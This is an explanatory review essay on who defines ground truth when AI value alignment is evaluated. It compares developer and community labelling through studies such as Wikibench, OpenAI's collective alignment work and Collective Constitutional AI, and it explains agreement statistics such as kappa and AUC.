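# Community-defined and developer-defined ground truth in evaluating AI value alignment

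## What is ground truth when the question is one of values?

Value alignment is the degree to which an AI system behaves in keeping with human values. Evaluators usually test it by comparing a model's outputs with a reference set of judgements, which people in machine learning call the ground truth. Hardly anyone asks who supplied the reference when the task is to say whether a photograph contains a bicycle, but the source matters a good deal when the task is to say whether a chatbot's advice is respectful or harmful, because reasonable people disagree and somebody has to decide whose answer counts. Developer-defined ground truth comes from those who build or commission the model, while community-defined ground truth comes from members of a group that uses the model or is affected by it.

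An autistic employee might ask a chatbot how to reply to a curt message from a manager. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), a paper on stereotypes in AI advice for autistic users, describes an earlier study of a similar situation. The participants preferred the chatbot's advice on workplace communication to that of a human confederate of the researchers, and liked its structured answers, "earnest" tone and convenience. Qualified practitioners thought the advice could be misleading or harmful, and that it often seemed to assume a neurotypical (non-autistic) point of view. Hypothetically, the chatbot company's policy team could check the same answer against its rules on health and employment advice and find no violation.

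Whether the chatbot passed depends on which of these verdicts the evaluator treats as correct. The users and the policy team would both pass it, but for unrelated reasons, so their agreement on this answer doesn't predict whether they will agree on the next one. The users were also divided among themselves, which raises separate problems. Some found that the model jumped to wrong assumptions about them.

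A label is one recorded judgement about one case, such as "acceptable" or "harmful", and an annotator is a person who gives labels. A rubric is a list of criteria for scoring a response. A specification, which some developers call a constitution or a model spec, is a developer's written statement of how its model should behave. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, defines ground truth as the "assumed correct" labels that developers use to train and evaluate models. A label is ground truth in this sense because someone has decided to treat it as true, not because of anything in the label itself.

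In practice, the developer mostly decides what counts as ground truth. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six families of language models, including GPT, Claude and Gemini, and describes alignment as making systems behave consistently with "user intentions and developer-designed policies". The developers have much the same aims (helpfulness, harmlessness, truthfulness), but they often leave unclear who chose those aims and rarely explain which should take priority when two of them conflict. Chalkidis also objects that the word "value" presents narrow service objectives as universal human values. That is a fair warning about vocabulary, though a company's rule may coincide with what most people want, as a rule against helping fraudsters presumably does. Testing a model against the company's own rule cannot show whether most people would want that rule.

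### Four choices, and who makes them

Every evaluation of this kind involves four choices. Someone picks the cases, which means deciding what questions to put to the chatbot and whether to include curt messages from managers. Someone sets the criteria, such as whether the advice is safe or whether it is useful to the person who asked. Someone gives the verdicts. And someone chooses the aggregation rule, which combines many people's labels into one verdict or score. If seven annotators call an answer acceptable and three call it harmful, the answer counts as acceptable under a majority vote, but as harmful under a rule that makes one serious objection enough to decide.

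Different parties can make each of these choices, so "developer-defined" and "community-defined" are the two ends of a range. Wikipedia's editors, for example, rely on software that flags damaging edits, and *Wikibench* (Kuo, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of collecting the labels for testing it. Under the older system, Wikilabels, Wikipedia volunteers label edits that someone else has selected. Each edit goes to a single volunteer, who cannot discuss it with others. The community provides the labels but does not make most of the other choices. With Wikibench, the replacement that Kuo and colleagues built, the volunteers choose which edits to include, record their individual labels, and then settle a primary label through discussion. During the field trial they also refined the definitions of the labels. All four choices moved towards the community, although the researchers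 still designed the software in which people made them.

Datasets such as Jigsaw's Toxic Comments are at the other end. Kuo and colleagues note that AI developers commissioned them and crowd workers labelled them. Munir and colleagues give a reason not to treat these labels as the public's view. On micro-work platforms, where people label data for small payments, annotators frequently report that requesters disapprove of subjective answers, and that departing from the instructions can lead to rejected payments and penalties across the platform. Workers therefore have good reason to guess what the requester wants. Labels bought from outsiders who follow the developer's instructions are thus developer-defined in the sense used here.

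An evaluation counts as participatory when users or affected people make at least one of the four choices. This threshold is deliberately low, and it leaves open how much any single choice matters.

### Applying a rule and reporting a view

Labelling tasks also differ in whether annotators apply a belief that someone else has written into the guidelines or report their own. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call the first kind prescriptive and the second descriptive in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. A social media company that needs software to enforce its content policy wants prescriptive labels, while a researcher studying what various people find hateful wants descriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues consider neither better in general, but they criticise datasets whose makers never chose between them, because the resulting labels neither survey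 people's beliefs nor apply any one belief consistently.

They ran a small experiment to show the difference. Sixty annotators, split at random into three groups of 20, labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group judged whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition. On average, two members of the same group gave the same label 73.9% of the time in the descriptive group, 93.7% in the prescriptive group and 72.5% in the control group. The detailed guidelines, not the wording of the question, raised agreement. The control group seem to have fallen back on their own opinions, and they disagreed about much the same posts as the descriptive group.

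Convergence of that sort shows that annotators can follow the guidelines, but not that the guidelines are right. Nearly all the confusion about ground truth in this field comes from conflating the two. Both communities and developers can take either a prescriptive or a descriptive approach. A community can write its own rules and have annotators apply them, which is prescriptive, and a developer can collect thousands of personal opinions, which is descriptive, while still controlling the cases and the rule for combining the answers.

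Researchers suspected that annotation guidelines produce artificial agreement before chatbots existed. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) criticized what they called the myth of "one truth", the assumption that every example has a single correct interpretation. Their evidence came mostly from medical sentences in which annotators had to name the relation between two terms. When a sentence linked a contrast agent to a disease in patients with kidney failure, some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and either reading is reasonable. Aroyo and Welty also cite guidelines from 2002 that treat geographic relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital" counts as placing her in the capital. Annotators who follow the rule will agree perfectly on a label that one clear reading of the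 sentence contradicts, which Aroyo and Welty describe as "perfuming" the agreement scores.

Their conclusion that truth outside mathematics is "entirely relative" goes well beyond this evidence. Their own annotators all agreed on a plainly worded sentence about antibiotics as the treatment for typhus. The examples show only that disagreement among annotators can carry information about the case, and that a rule that removes the disagreement also removes that information. If this holds for medical sentences, it probably holds for judgements of harm too.

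*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) openly takes the opposite side. Berlin and Swanda both work for Cisco, which sells systems that detect harmful content. They write a "constitution" for each category of harm, a long document of definitions, exceptions and worked examples; the one for harassment runs to over 300 lines. Four human annotators then labelled 392 conversations from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, with the full documents in front of them. One request asked how to download a copyrighted film for free. The constitution lists piracy as a non-violent crime, but three of the four annotators did not flag the request, and the same happened in about a hundred similar cases. Berlin and Swanda count this as a failure by the three, who in their view followed the intuition that piracy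 isn't really a crime instead of the written text.

Under a prescriptive scheme that is the correct description, since "annotator error" means departure from the document and nothing else. Three people in four can be wrong. Under a descriptive scheme the same labels might be a finding about how people regard film piracy, and a majority vote would make the constitution the outlier. (Might be, because Berlin and Swanda also report that annotators often filed a conversation under a neighbouring category instead of the one in question. The votes alone don't reveal which of the two happened here.)

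Sometimes the constitution is judged to be at fault. One of the four annotators flagged a request for an article claiming that the death toll of the Armenian Genocide was grossly inflated, but the hate speech constitution had no ruling on genocide denial, which the paper calls a genuine gap. The first version of the harassment constitution missed 26 conversations, 23 of which all four annotators had labelled as harassment. Seventeen of the 26 were requests to fabricate defamatory material about named politicians. Later amendments cut the share of missed cases from 65% to 48%. The amendments came from cases on which several language models disagreed, and a human reviewer accepted or rejected each amendment. Even unanimous annotators therefore do not overrule the text, and whoever may amend it controls the criteria.

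Some annotator errors are mistakes under any labelling scheme. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) examines DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations with safety ratings from 123 people each. Some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had written something vile, although the task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Other raters objected to replies that changed the subject instead of refusing. Safety experts had labelled those replies safe, but the policy did not settle whether deflection was acceptable, and Oesterling and colleagues grant that the raters had a point. They want to separate unclear wording, which calls for a clearer policy, from real differences in values, which call for deliberation. They also admit that the line is often blurry, because clarifying a rule tends to require a choice between values.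 This seems to me the main weakness of prescriptive labelling as a source of ground truth about values, because a company can settle a dispute over what is right by editing its policy, without anyone outside knowing there was a dispute.

### Agreement, raw and corrected for chance

Once a reference exists, the evaluator needs to measure how well the model matches it. The obvious measure is raw agreement, the percentage of cases in which the model's label matches the reference label. Raw agreement can be badly misleading when one label is much more common than the other.

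In an invented example, a community accepts 80 of 100 chatbot responses, and two models then judge the same 100. The first model accepts everything, so its raw agreement with the community is 80%, even though it doesn't distinguish good responses from bad ones. The second model, like the community, accepts 80 responses, though not quite the same 80, and its raw agreement is 84%. The two scores are close, but only the second model rejects any of the 20 responses that the community rejected. It rejects 12 of them.

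Chance-corrected agreement brings this out. The most common version, Cohen's kappa, starts from the agreement that the frequencies of the labels alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the first model, expected agreement is 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.80, the same as observed agreement, so kappa is 0. For the second, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than the frequencies would give, and negative values mean worse. The correction also changes the picture in the hate speech experiment, where agreement of 74% had seemed respectable. Using Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger groups of raters, Röttger and colleagues got 0.20 for the descriptive group, 0.78 for the prescriptive group and 0.15 for the control group.

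*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested how language models behave as mental health counsellors, using a language model as an automated judge to decide which replies were harmful. To check the judge, two experts independently labelled 100 dialogues as harmful or not, and the researchers dropped the dialogues on which an expert stayed neutral. The judge's raw agreement was 86.8% with expert A, 80.0% with expert B, and 77.9% with a combined reference drawn from both experts' labels. Lee and colleagues call this strong alignment. But the corresponding kappas, which correct for agreement expected by chance, were 0.33, 0.39 and 0.34, and a conventional scale rates these as only "fair".

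The reason for the gap can be worked out from the paper's precision and recall figures. Expert A called 82 of 91 dialogues harmful, so a judge that always answered "harmful" would have agreed with expert A on 90% of them, more often than the actual judge did. The actual judge recognised four of the nine dialogues that expert A considered harmless. Expert B called 23 of 90 dialogues harmless, and the actual judge agreed with expert B more often than a judge that always answered "harmful" would have (80% against 74%). The actual judge is therefore closer to expert A by raw agreement but closer to expert B by kappa.

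I would not rely heavily on either ranking. There were only nine harmless dialogues, so two more correct calls by the judge would have raised kappa for expert A from 0.33 to about 0.49. Kappa also takes the reference labels as given. Construct validity is the question of whether those labels measure the intended property, and no agreement statistic can settle it.

Some systems give each case a score instead of a yes or no, and researchers often report the AUC, or "area under the curve", for these systems. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case, such as a response labeled unsafe in the reference data, gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Oesterling and colleagues report an AUC of 0.88 for a simple model of GPT-4o's safety labels, which means the model scores an unsafe response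 above a safe one about 88 times in 100.

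## How much does the verdict on a model depend on who defines the ground truth?

Changing who defines the ground truth can change which model ranks first. On Wikipedia, Kuo and colleagues found that the labels editors made with Wikibench ranked two detectors of damaging edits in the opposite order from the developers' own test. Two larger studies, one by OpenAI and one by Anthropic with the Collective Intelligence Project, seem to suggest that the choice matters less, although the public did not compare rival models by its own criteria in either study.

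### Two detectors of damaging edits

ORES, the older detector, learned from labels in which Wikipedia editors had stated whether an edit damaged the article and whether its author meant well. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, built Revert-Risk to replace it. Revert-Risk learned from the site's history instead, and predicts how likely someone else is to revert, or undo, an edit. Its developers describe reverts as "implicit annotations". They report in its documentation that Revert-Risk predicts reverts better than ORES "in almost all scenarios".

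Kuo and colleagues recruited twelve English Wikipedia editors for a week. Their experience patrolling recent edits ranged from months to years, and the busiest had made about 48,000 edits. They built a set of 757 edits and labelled 61% of them damaging. Against those labels, ORES had an AUC of 0.84 and Revert-Risk 0.79. The paper gives no margin of error, but by the usual approximation for an AUC, the difference of 0.05 is a little over two standard errors. Sampling chance therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, though it is not large.

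ORES and Revert-Risk disagreed about an edit that repaired vandalism and that the vandal kept undoing. The participating editors and ORES both classified the repair as harmless, while Revert-Risk flagged it. The flag was correct as a prediction, because the repair was reverted, but a patroller who trusted it would have acted against the editor who was countering the vandalism. Revert-Risk is therefore right about this edit if past reverts are the ground truth, and ORES is right if the editors' labels are.

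The developers set the criterion by treating reverted edits as damaging. The people who revert edits are Wikipedia users too, so the comparison isn't strictly between developers and a community. Reverts are trace data, or records of past behaviour, and people revert edits for many reasons besides damage.

The result could also be explained by how the models were trained, since each did better on the kind of label it had learned from. ORES was trained on editors' explicit judgements of damage, and Revert-Risk was trained on reverts. The two tests also used different edits. Scoring both models on the same 757 edits, once against the editors' labels and once against the reverts, would isolate the effect of the choice of ground truth, but Kuo and colleagues report only the scores against the labels. Aaron Halfaker, who co-wrote the study, had also co-written a 2020 paper on ORES, which is a reason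 to want a replication by someone else.

### How solid are the editors' labels?

The editors made most of the four choices. They picked the edits during their ordinary patrolling, except for 90 that the researchers had drawn from Wikilabels for a later check. The researchers supplied two labels, one for damage and one for intent, with a one-line definition of each, but the editors soon rewrote both definitions. The debate over damage began with an edit that added links to an article already full of them. One editor thought that overlinking made the text harder to read, and another replied that this was not really damage. Under the new definition, editors judge whether the article is better after the edit than before. If it is neither better nor worse, the edit counts as "not damaging" by default, which settles many borderline cases in advance.

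Anyone could change an edit's primary label, much as anyone can change a Wikipedia article. The software did not set labels by majority vote, because under Wikipedia's principles polling is no substitute for discussion. The researchers still chose which models to compare and chose the AUC as the measure.

Discussion sometimes improved a verdict. One editor saw nothing wrong with a new image in an article about a Southeast Asian coffee until a participant from Singapore explained that the company logo in it made it a copyright violation. Another participant worried that, because labels carry usernames, "small guys" might follow the "big guys". Only 57% of the edits received labels from two or more people, though, which leaves about 325 with a single labeller. Wikibench sets the primary label to whatever the first person submits, so for those edits the community's consensus is one editor's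 judgement, a weakness of Wikilabels that Wikibench was meant to fix.

Where an edit did have several labels, Kuo and colleagues compared how far the labels differed with how many editors had marked theirs as low in confidence. The combinations have different meanings:

| | Editors mostly confident | Editors mostly unsure |
|---|---|---|
| **Labels agree** | Clear cases, which make up the majority | Edge cases on which people still agree |
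| **Labels conflict** | Genuine differences of view | Edits that are ambiguous in themselves |

One genuine difference concerned an edit that split one link into two. Some participants called it damaging because it broke Wikipedia's style guideline, while others said that it read better and that the guideline wasn't mandatory. More information about the edit might settle an ambiguous case, but it would not settle this one. The comparison of ORES with Revert-Risk used only the primary labels, not these distinctions, so a wrong answer on the split link counted as much against a model as a wrong answer on plain vandalism.

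Kuo and colleagues checked whether other editors would agree with the primary labels. For the 90 edits that already had a label from Wikilabels, they compared that label with the new one from Wikibench. The two differed on 33 edits (27 on damage, 18 on intent, some on both). Five other editors then labelled those 33 through Wikipedia's normal process of discussion, without seeing either earlier label, and their consensus tended to match Wikibench's. This is decent evidence that a verdict reached by discussion is more repeatable than one volunteer's opinion. It is weaker evidence about Wikipedia's editors at large, since the five had already signed up for the main study or shown an interest in it.

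The 33 disputed edits also show that members of the same community gave different answers about the same edits more than a third of the time, depending on whether they worked alone or together. That rate is inflated because the researchers deliberately filled two-thirds of the sample with edits that earlier labellers had marked "unsure" or whose outcome had conflicted with their label. Even so, the community clearly has no single, fixed set of labels for a developer to consult or ignore.

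The participants attached a statement to their dataset saying that it was not a representative sample of edits, and that any use on Wikipedia outside the research project would need a strong consensus first. One participant had pointed out that damaging edits were heavily overrepresented.

Neither model has disappeared since. *Help migrate WikiLoop*, a ticket in Wikimedia's public task tracker, Phabricator, describes a plan to retire the ORES servers and move their models to a newer platform, Lift Wing, and offers Revert-Risk as a "more precise/performant alternative". Another ticket, *Add revertrisk-language-agnostic to RecentChanges filters*, proposes Revert-Risk as a complement to the older models in the filters that patrollers use, and it was still open in March 2026. When part of the system failed on 23 February 2026, someone reported on Phabricator that the ORES and Lift Wing filtering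 of recent changes had stopped working, which suggests that the filters were still in use.

The foundation favors Revert-Risk for its coverage as much as its accuracy. The older approach needs a separate model for each wiki and had reached about 33 of some 330, while Revert-Risk works in any language. An English-language test with twelve editors can't measure that benefit. Kuo and colleagues found that Revert-Risk flagged too many harmless edits, but they had set its cut-off at about 0.65. The proposed filter would start at a score of 0.95, and a stricter filter would raise fewer false alarms.

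### A thousand participants and OpenAI's specification

A company's specification can also serve as a reference, in which case it matters whether the public would have decided the same cases the same way. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. They didn't read OpenAI's specification, the Model Spec. Each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts with no undisputed ideal answer, ranked four candidate responses to each prompt by personal preference, and explained the ranking. GPT-4o wrote one of the four responses, and OpenAI generated the other three to cover a range of realistic opinions.

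A reasoning model, which OpenAI calls the Model Spec Ranker, then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. In the main result, which uses GPT-5 Thinking as the ranker, people agreed with the ranker about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreement was concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

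If the 80% figure counts pairs of responses that the person and the ranker put in the same order, a common way to compare rankings, then random ordering would score 50%. Correcting for chance gives (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6, which is respectable but well short of consensus. The most useful comparison would be with how often two participants agreed with each other. If that were also about 80%, the specification would be as close to a typical participant as another participant is, whereas if it were 95%, the specification would be an outlier.

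An average also depends on the mix of prompts, and OpenAI acknowledges that its selection of prompts shaped the feedback. Suppose people agree with the ranker 90% of the time on ordinary questions and 40% of the time on questions about the limits of acceptable speech. If 80 of every 100 questions are ordinary, the average is 80%. If only 50 are, it falls to 65%, even though agreement on each type of question is unchanged.

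The ranker is a bigger problem. The Model Spec is too loosely worded to yield a single ranking, so the ranker has to interpret it, and another model might do so differently. OpenAI's example is the statement that the model should generally fulfil requests from any point on the opinion spectrum, which could lead to quite different rankings. The ranker's earlier training also included data on human preferences, which OpenAI says probably influences how it interprets the document. If so, part of the 80% may reflect what the ranker had already learned about people's tastes, and agreement with the written text alone would be lower.

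The participants therefore fully controlled only one of the four choices, the verdicts. They had some say in the criteria, since they scored ready-made rubrics and wrote their own, but OpenAI chose the cases and decided how to turn thousands of rankings into a result. The study also tested a document against public opinion rather than comparing models, so it bears on model rankings only indirectly.

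OpenAI used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec in two ways. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted amendments and kept those that brought the ranker into closer agreement with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted amendments, and a model then checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

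OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and set others aside. One it adopted clarified that the model may produce political content on any topic for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants also supported political content tailored to particular groups or people, but OpenAI refused this because of the risk of large-scale targeted persuasion. They supported erotica for consenting adults too, but OpenAI deferred that proposal.

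OpenAI's argument for the refusals has some force, so they don't prove that the consultation was for show. Participants judged single responses in isolation. Someone who ranks a well-written campaign message first has not approved a million such messages, each tailored to its reader, and someone who would allow erotica on one prompt may not have considered children's safety. A ranking task of this kind can't capture such considerations. However, OpenAI also decided which considerations were missing. It had said in advance that it was less likely to change rules higher in the specification's hierarchy, so the public had most influence over the lower rules, which OpenAI held less firmly.

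The arrangement has remained much the same. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, a broad group of internal staff approves them, and public feedback is one of several inputs. Alongside that account, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the specification's statements as possible. A high score means that a model follows the specification. On political content or erotica, where the participants' preferences differed from the specification, a model could raise its score by moving further from what they wanted.

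### Principles from the public, tests from the researchers

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model on principles supplied by the public. They recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements, including one that the AI should be respectful, and cast 38,252 votes.

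The researchers first cut the statements to 275. They removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse, along with statements they thought training could not act on, such as "The AI should report illegal activity". They then kept the statements with the highest "group-aware consensus". Polis had sorted the voters into two groups by their pattern of votes, and the score for a statement multiplies the estimated probabilities that a member of each group agrees with it:

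consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

If 95% of one group and 50% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.475. This is below the effective cut-off of 0.723, so the statement fails even if the first group is large enough to give it a comfortable overall majority. A statement with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes.

Huang and colleagues counted 95 separate ideas in the constitution that Anthropic used for its Claude models, then took statements from the top of the public's list until those also covered 95 ideas. This made for a cleaner experiment, but it meant that the developer's document, rather than the participants, determined the length of the public's constitution. The researchers also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions beginning "Choose the response that...".

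Huang and colleagues estimate that about half the concepts in the two constitutions overlap. The public's version puts more weight on objectivity, impartiality and access for people with disabilities, and it more often describes what the AI should do than what it should avoid. The 50% figure is rough because it depends on judgement calls, such as whether a public principle against sexual harassment matches a company principle against responses that are "harassing, or hateful". Seven of the 21 statements used to start the voting also came from Anthropic's principles, although the researchers doubt that this mattered much among 275 statements.

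They then trained two models with the same data, settings and random seed but different constitutions. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the model with the public's constitution scored 72.3% and the one with Anthropic's scored 72.4%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 85.6% and 85.2%. Paid raters who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful. On harm, the models were 22 Elo points apart, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. It isn't clear which model did better, because the paper labels the same score "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another. The clearest difference was on BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories, with a comparatively large improvement on disability.

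The participants supplied criteria for training, but the evaluation was developer-defined throughout. The researchers chose every benchmark, and the paid raters used the researchers' two scales. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution, and they suggest tailoring future tests to the constitution being evaluated.

Huang and colleagues also tested the models on OpinionQA, which compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of various American political groups. The model trained on the public's constitution matched every group slightly less well than the model trained on Anthropic's, by two to three percentage points. They think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, as its principles on impartiality would lead it to do. So a model can score worse at representing the public because it does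 what the public asked. Anthropic's constitution ranks first if OpinionQA is the ground truth, but the public's might well rank first on a test of impartiality.

The two models also gave noticeably different answers when the researchers looked for differences. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. General tests of knowledge and mathematics would not detect this difference. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often ordinary users would notice a difference.

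### When a new reference can reverse a ranking

Some simple arithmetic helps to explain why the Wikipedia ranking flipped and the others barely moved. Suppose that two models each label the same cases acceptable or harmful, and that the evaluator compares their accuracy. Where the models give the same label, they are right or wrong together, whatever the reference. Only the cases on which they differ can affect the ranking. Changing the reference label on one of those cases takes a point from one model and gives it to the other, so it shifts the gap between them by two cases. If two references agree on a share *a* of the cases, then switching between them can change the gap by at most

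2 × (1 − *a*)

A lead larger than this is safe. If the developer's labels and the community's agree on 95% of cases, no lead of more than 10 percentage points can be reversed. If they agree on 80%, even a lead of nearly 40 points could be, at least in principle. (OpenAI's 80% concerns rankings of responses, so the formula does not apply to it directly.)

The limit is a worst case, but a small lead can reverse even when the two sets of labels nearly agree. Suppose two models are tested on 1,000 cases and give different answers on 100 of them. By the developer's labels, the first model is right on 70 of the 100 and the second on 30, a lead of four percentage points across all 1,000 cases. If the community disagrees with the developer on 25 cases, all among those 70, the first model is right on 45 and the second on 55. The ranking has reversed, although the community and the developer agree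 on 97.5% of the labels.

Whether this happens depends on whether the models and the references disagree about the same cases. On Wikipedia, one model had learned to predict damage and the other to predict reverts, so the models tended to differ on the same edits that the two references differed on. The two constitutional models, however, had nearly everything in common, and most of the tests had little to do with the principles that separated them.

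The same reasoning suggests that a developer's verdict is least reliable on political, sexual and conspiratorial content, which accounted for most of the disagreement between OpenAI's participants and the Model Spec. Replacing the company's labels with the public's would probably not change the ranking of two chatbots that differ mainly in how often they admit uncertainty, but it might well change the ranking of two that differ mainly in what they will write about an election. An evaluator with only a few hours of a community's time could therefore run both models first and ask people to label only the cases where the models' answers differ.

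## How do community labels differ from expert labels?

Asking a community to label the cases where two models differ helps only if its members are good judges of those cases, which depends on the subject. Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair asks a chatbot how much ibuprofen she can safely take with her other medicines. The chatbot names a dose and adds that she is an inspiration for coping so well. A pharmacist can tell whether the dose is safe, but the woman is probably a better judge of whether the compliment is condescending, because she has heard it many times and knows how people who say it tend to treat her.

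Technical knowledge and first-hand experience are both reasons to expect an accurate label. A stake in the outcome is a reason to listen to someone, but it doesn't make their label more accurate. For example, a woman who asks a chatbot what dose of a tablet to take has a claim to be heard on whether chatbots should name doses at all and how cautious they should be, because she will be taking the tablets, but that doesn't help her check the dose. Community labels usually draw on both experience and stake, and evaluators sometimes ask community members for technical judgements too. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had community members in India rate chatbots' health answers for accuracy as well as clarity and helpfulness.

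### Clinicians and laypeople

Clinical training seems to help people notice things in a chatbot's reply that others miss. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post as a friend, as a therapist, and with no assigned role. The study focused mainly on "endorsement", which means agreeing with the user's account of what caused the trouble or who behaved badly. A reply can comfort someone whose friend cancelled dinner without agreeing that the friend is selfish. Two raters from a university counselling programme labelled 60 of the replies. Ninety-four American adults recruited online labelled the same 60 and 30 more, with about three people labelling each reply.

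Both trained raters found some form of endorsement in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters found it in 18 of those (60%). Where both trained raters found none, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. The lay raters considered the three roles about equally helpful, with averages between 2.73 and 2.87 on a scale from 0 to 4. Across the full set of replies, however, the friend endorsed more than the therapist did, a difference that an evaluator who asked only about helpfulness would have missed.

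However, the trained raters are a less reliable reference than the 60% suggests. They agreed well on how far a reply soothed the user (weighted kappa of 0.80), but their kappa for endorsement was 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64. Agreement between the average lay and average expert scores for endorsement was 0.41, about the same as between the two experts. Averaging removes individual quirks, so this comparison favors the laypeople. The same comparison for soothing gives 0.53, against 0.80 between the experts. By this measure, the benefit of training is clearer for soothing than for endorsement, which fits poorly with the paper's emphasis.

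Endorsement isn't always a fault. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that it may suit a user who has been treated unfairly, and the trained raters recorded the extent of it, not whether it did harm. The laypeople were reading strangers' posts, had no stake in the replies, and may not have experienced similar situations, so the study can't show what the people who wrote the posts would have noticed.

Other comparisons give mixed results. For some conversations in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), crowdworkers disagreed about whether a reply validated or dismissed the other person's feelings, but no two experts did. The experts called one reply dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everybody goes through, which is easy to mistake for reassurance. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), therapists' ratings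 of language models' answers followed similar trends to ordinary participants' ratings, and both groups were generally favourable. This is weak evidence of agreement, since there were only 23 responses from therapists, but it is a reason not to assume a large gap everywhere.

Experts can also disagree badly among themselves. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses on mental health. Their intraclass correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, where a value near 1 means that raters distinguish good responses from bad ones in the same way and a value near 0 means that they don't. The paper attributes this to principled differences over what an appropriate response is and what AI should do. Each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own ratings. If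 the paper is right, though, averaging the three sets of labels could produce a ground truth that none of the psychiatrists believes.

Evaluations can use clinicians' knowledge without relying on their individual verdicts by having them write the criteria. For *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write criteria for replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, and non-specialist raters then reached substantial agreement. Other psychiatrists might have written different criteria, though.

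### Insiders and outsiders

First-hand experience has a measurable effect on labels. In *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024) collected 200 social media comments and classed 175 of them as ableist, meaning prejudiced against disabled people. They asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate up to ten comments each on a ten-point scale. On average, the disabled participants rated the ableist comments higher for both toxicity (7.07 versus 6.01) and ableism (7.15 versus 6.19). The two groups rated the 25 harmless comments almost identically (2.55 and 2.44 for toxicity, 2.23 and 2.25 for ableism), so the disabled participants distinguished more sharply between the two sets of comments and were not just harsher raters.

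The researchers had four language models, all now old, rate the same comments. The models tended to underrate condescension phrased as praise. Disabled participants rated the toxicity of "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" at 9.67, while GPT-4 rated it at 3.80. Some models also rated other comments too high. One comment explained that a certain word for people with dwarfism is a slur. Claude rated its ableism at 6.6, while disabled participants rated it at 1.33. Participants' explanations sometimes included facts as well as reactions. When a comment claimed that blind people can't have light-sensitive migraines, one participant pointed out that many legally blind people still have some sight.

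The choice of raters also changes which model looks best. The models' average ableism scores for the ableist comments were 5.49 for Gemini, 7.34 for Llama, 7.73 for GPT-4 and 8.23 for Claude. Llama is closest to the disabled participants' average of 7.15, and Gemini is furthest from it. Gemini is closest to the non-disabled participants' average of 6.19, and Claude is furthest from it. These rankings are rough, because a model can match a group's average and still disagree with the group on individual comments.

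There are two reasons for caution about using the disabled participants' ratings as ground truth. First, Phutane and colleagues found many of the comments by searching for posts in which disabled people had called something out as ableist, which probably widens the gap between the groups. Second, disabled people's experiences differ. About a third of the disabled participants across the whole study, including a later stage on the models' explanations, were blind or had low vision, so many of those who rated a remark about a blind person's dress sense may never have received one like it.

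*Towards Geographic Inclusion in the Evaluation of Text-to-Image Models* (Hall, Bell and colleagues, 2024) collected over 65,000 annotations from people in Africa, Europe and Southeast Asia. The annotators looked at pictures of six everyday things, such as cars, cooking pots and storefronts, and marked the regions where similar objects and backgrounds exist. Some pictures were real photographs, and two image generators made the rest.

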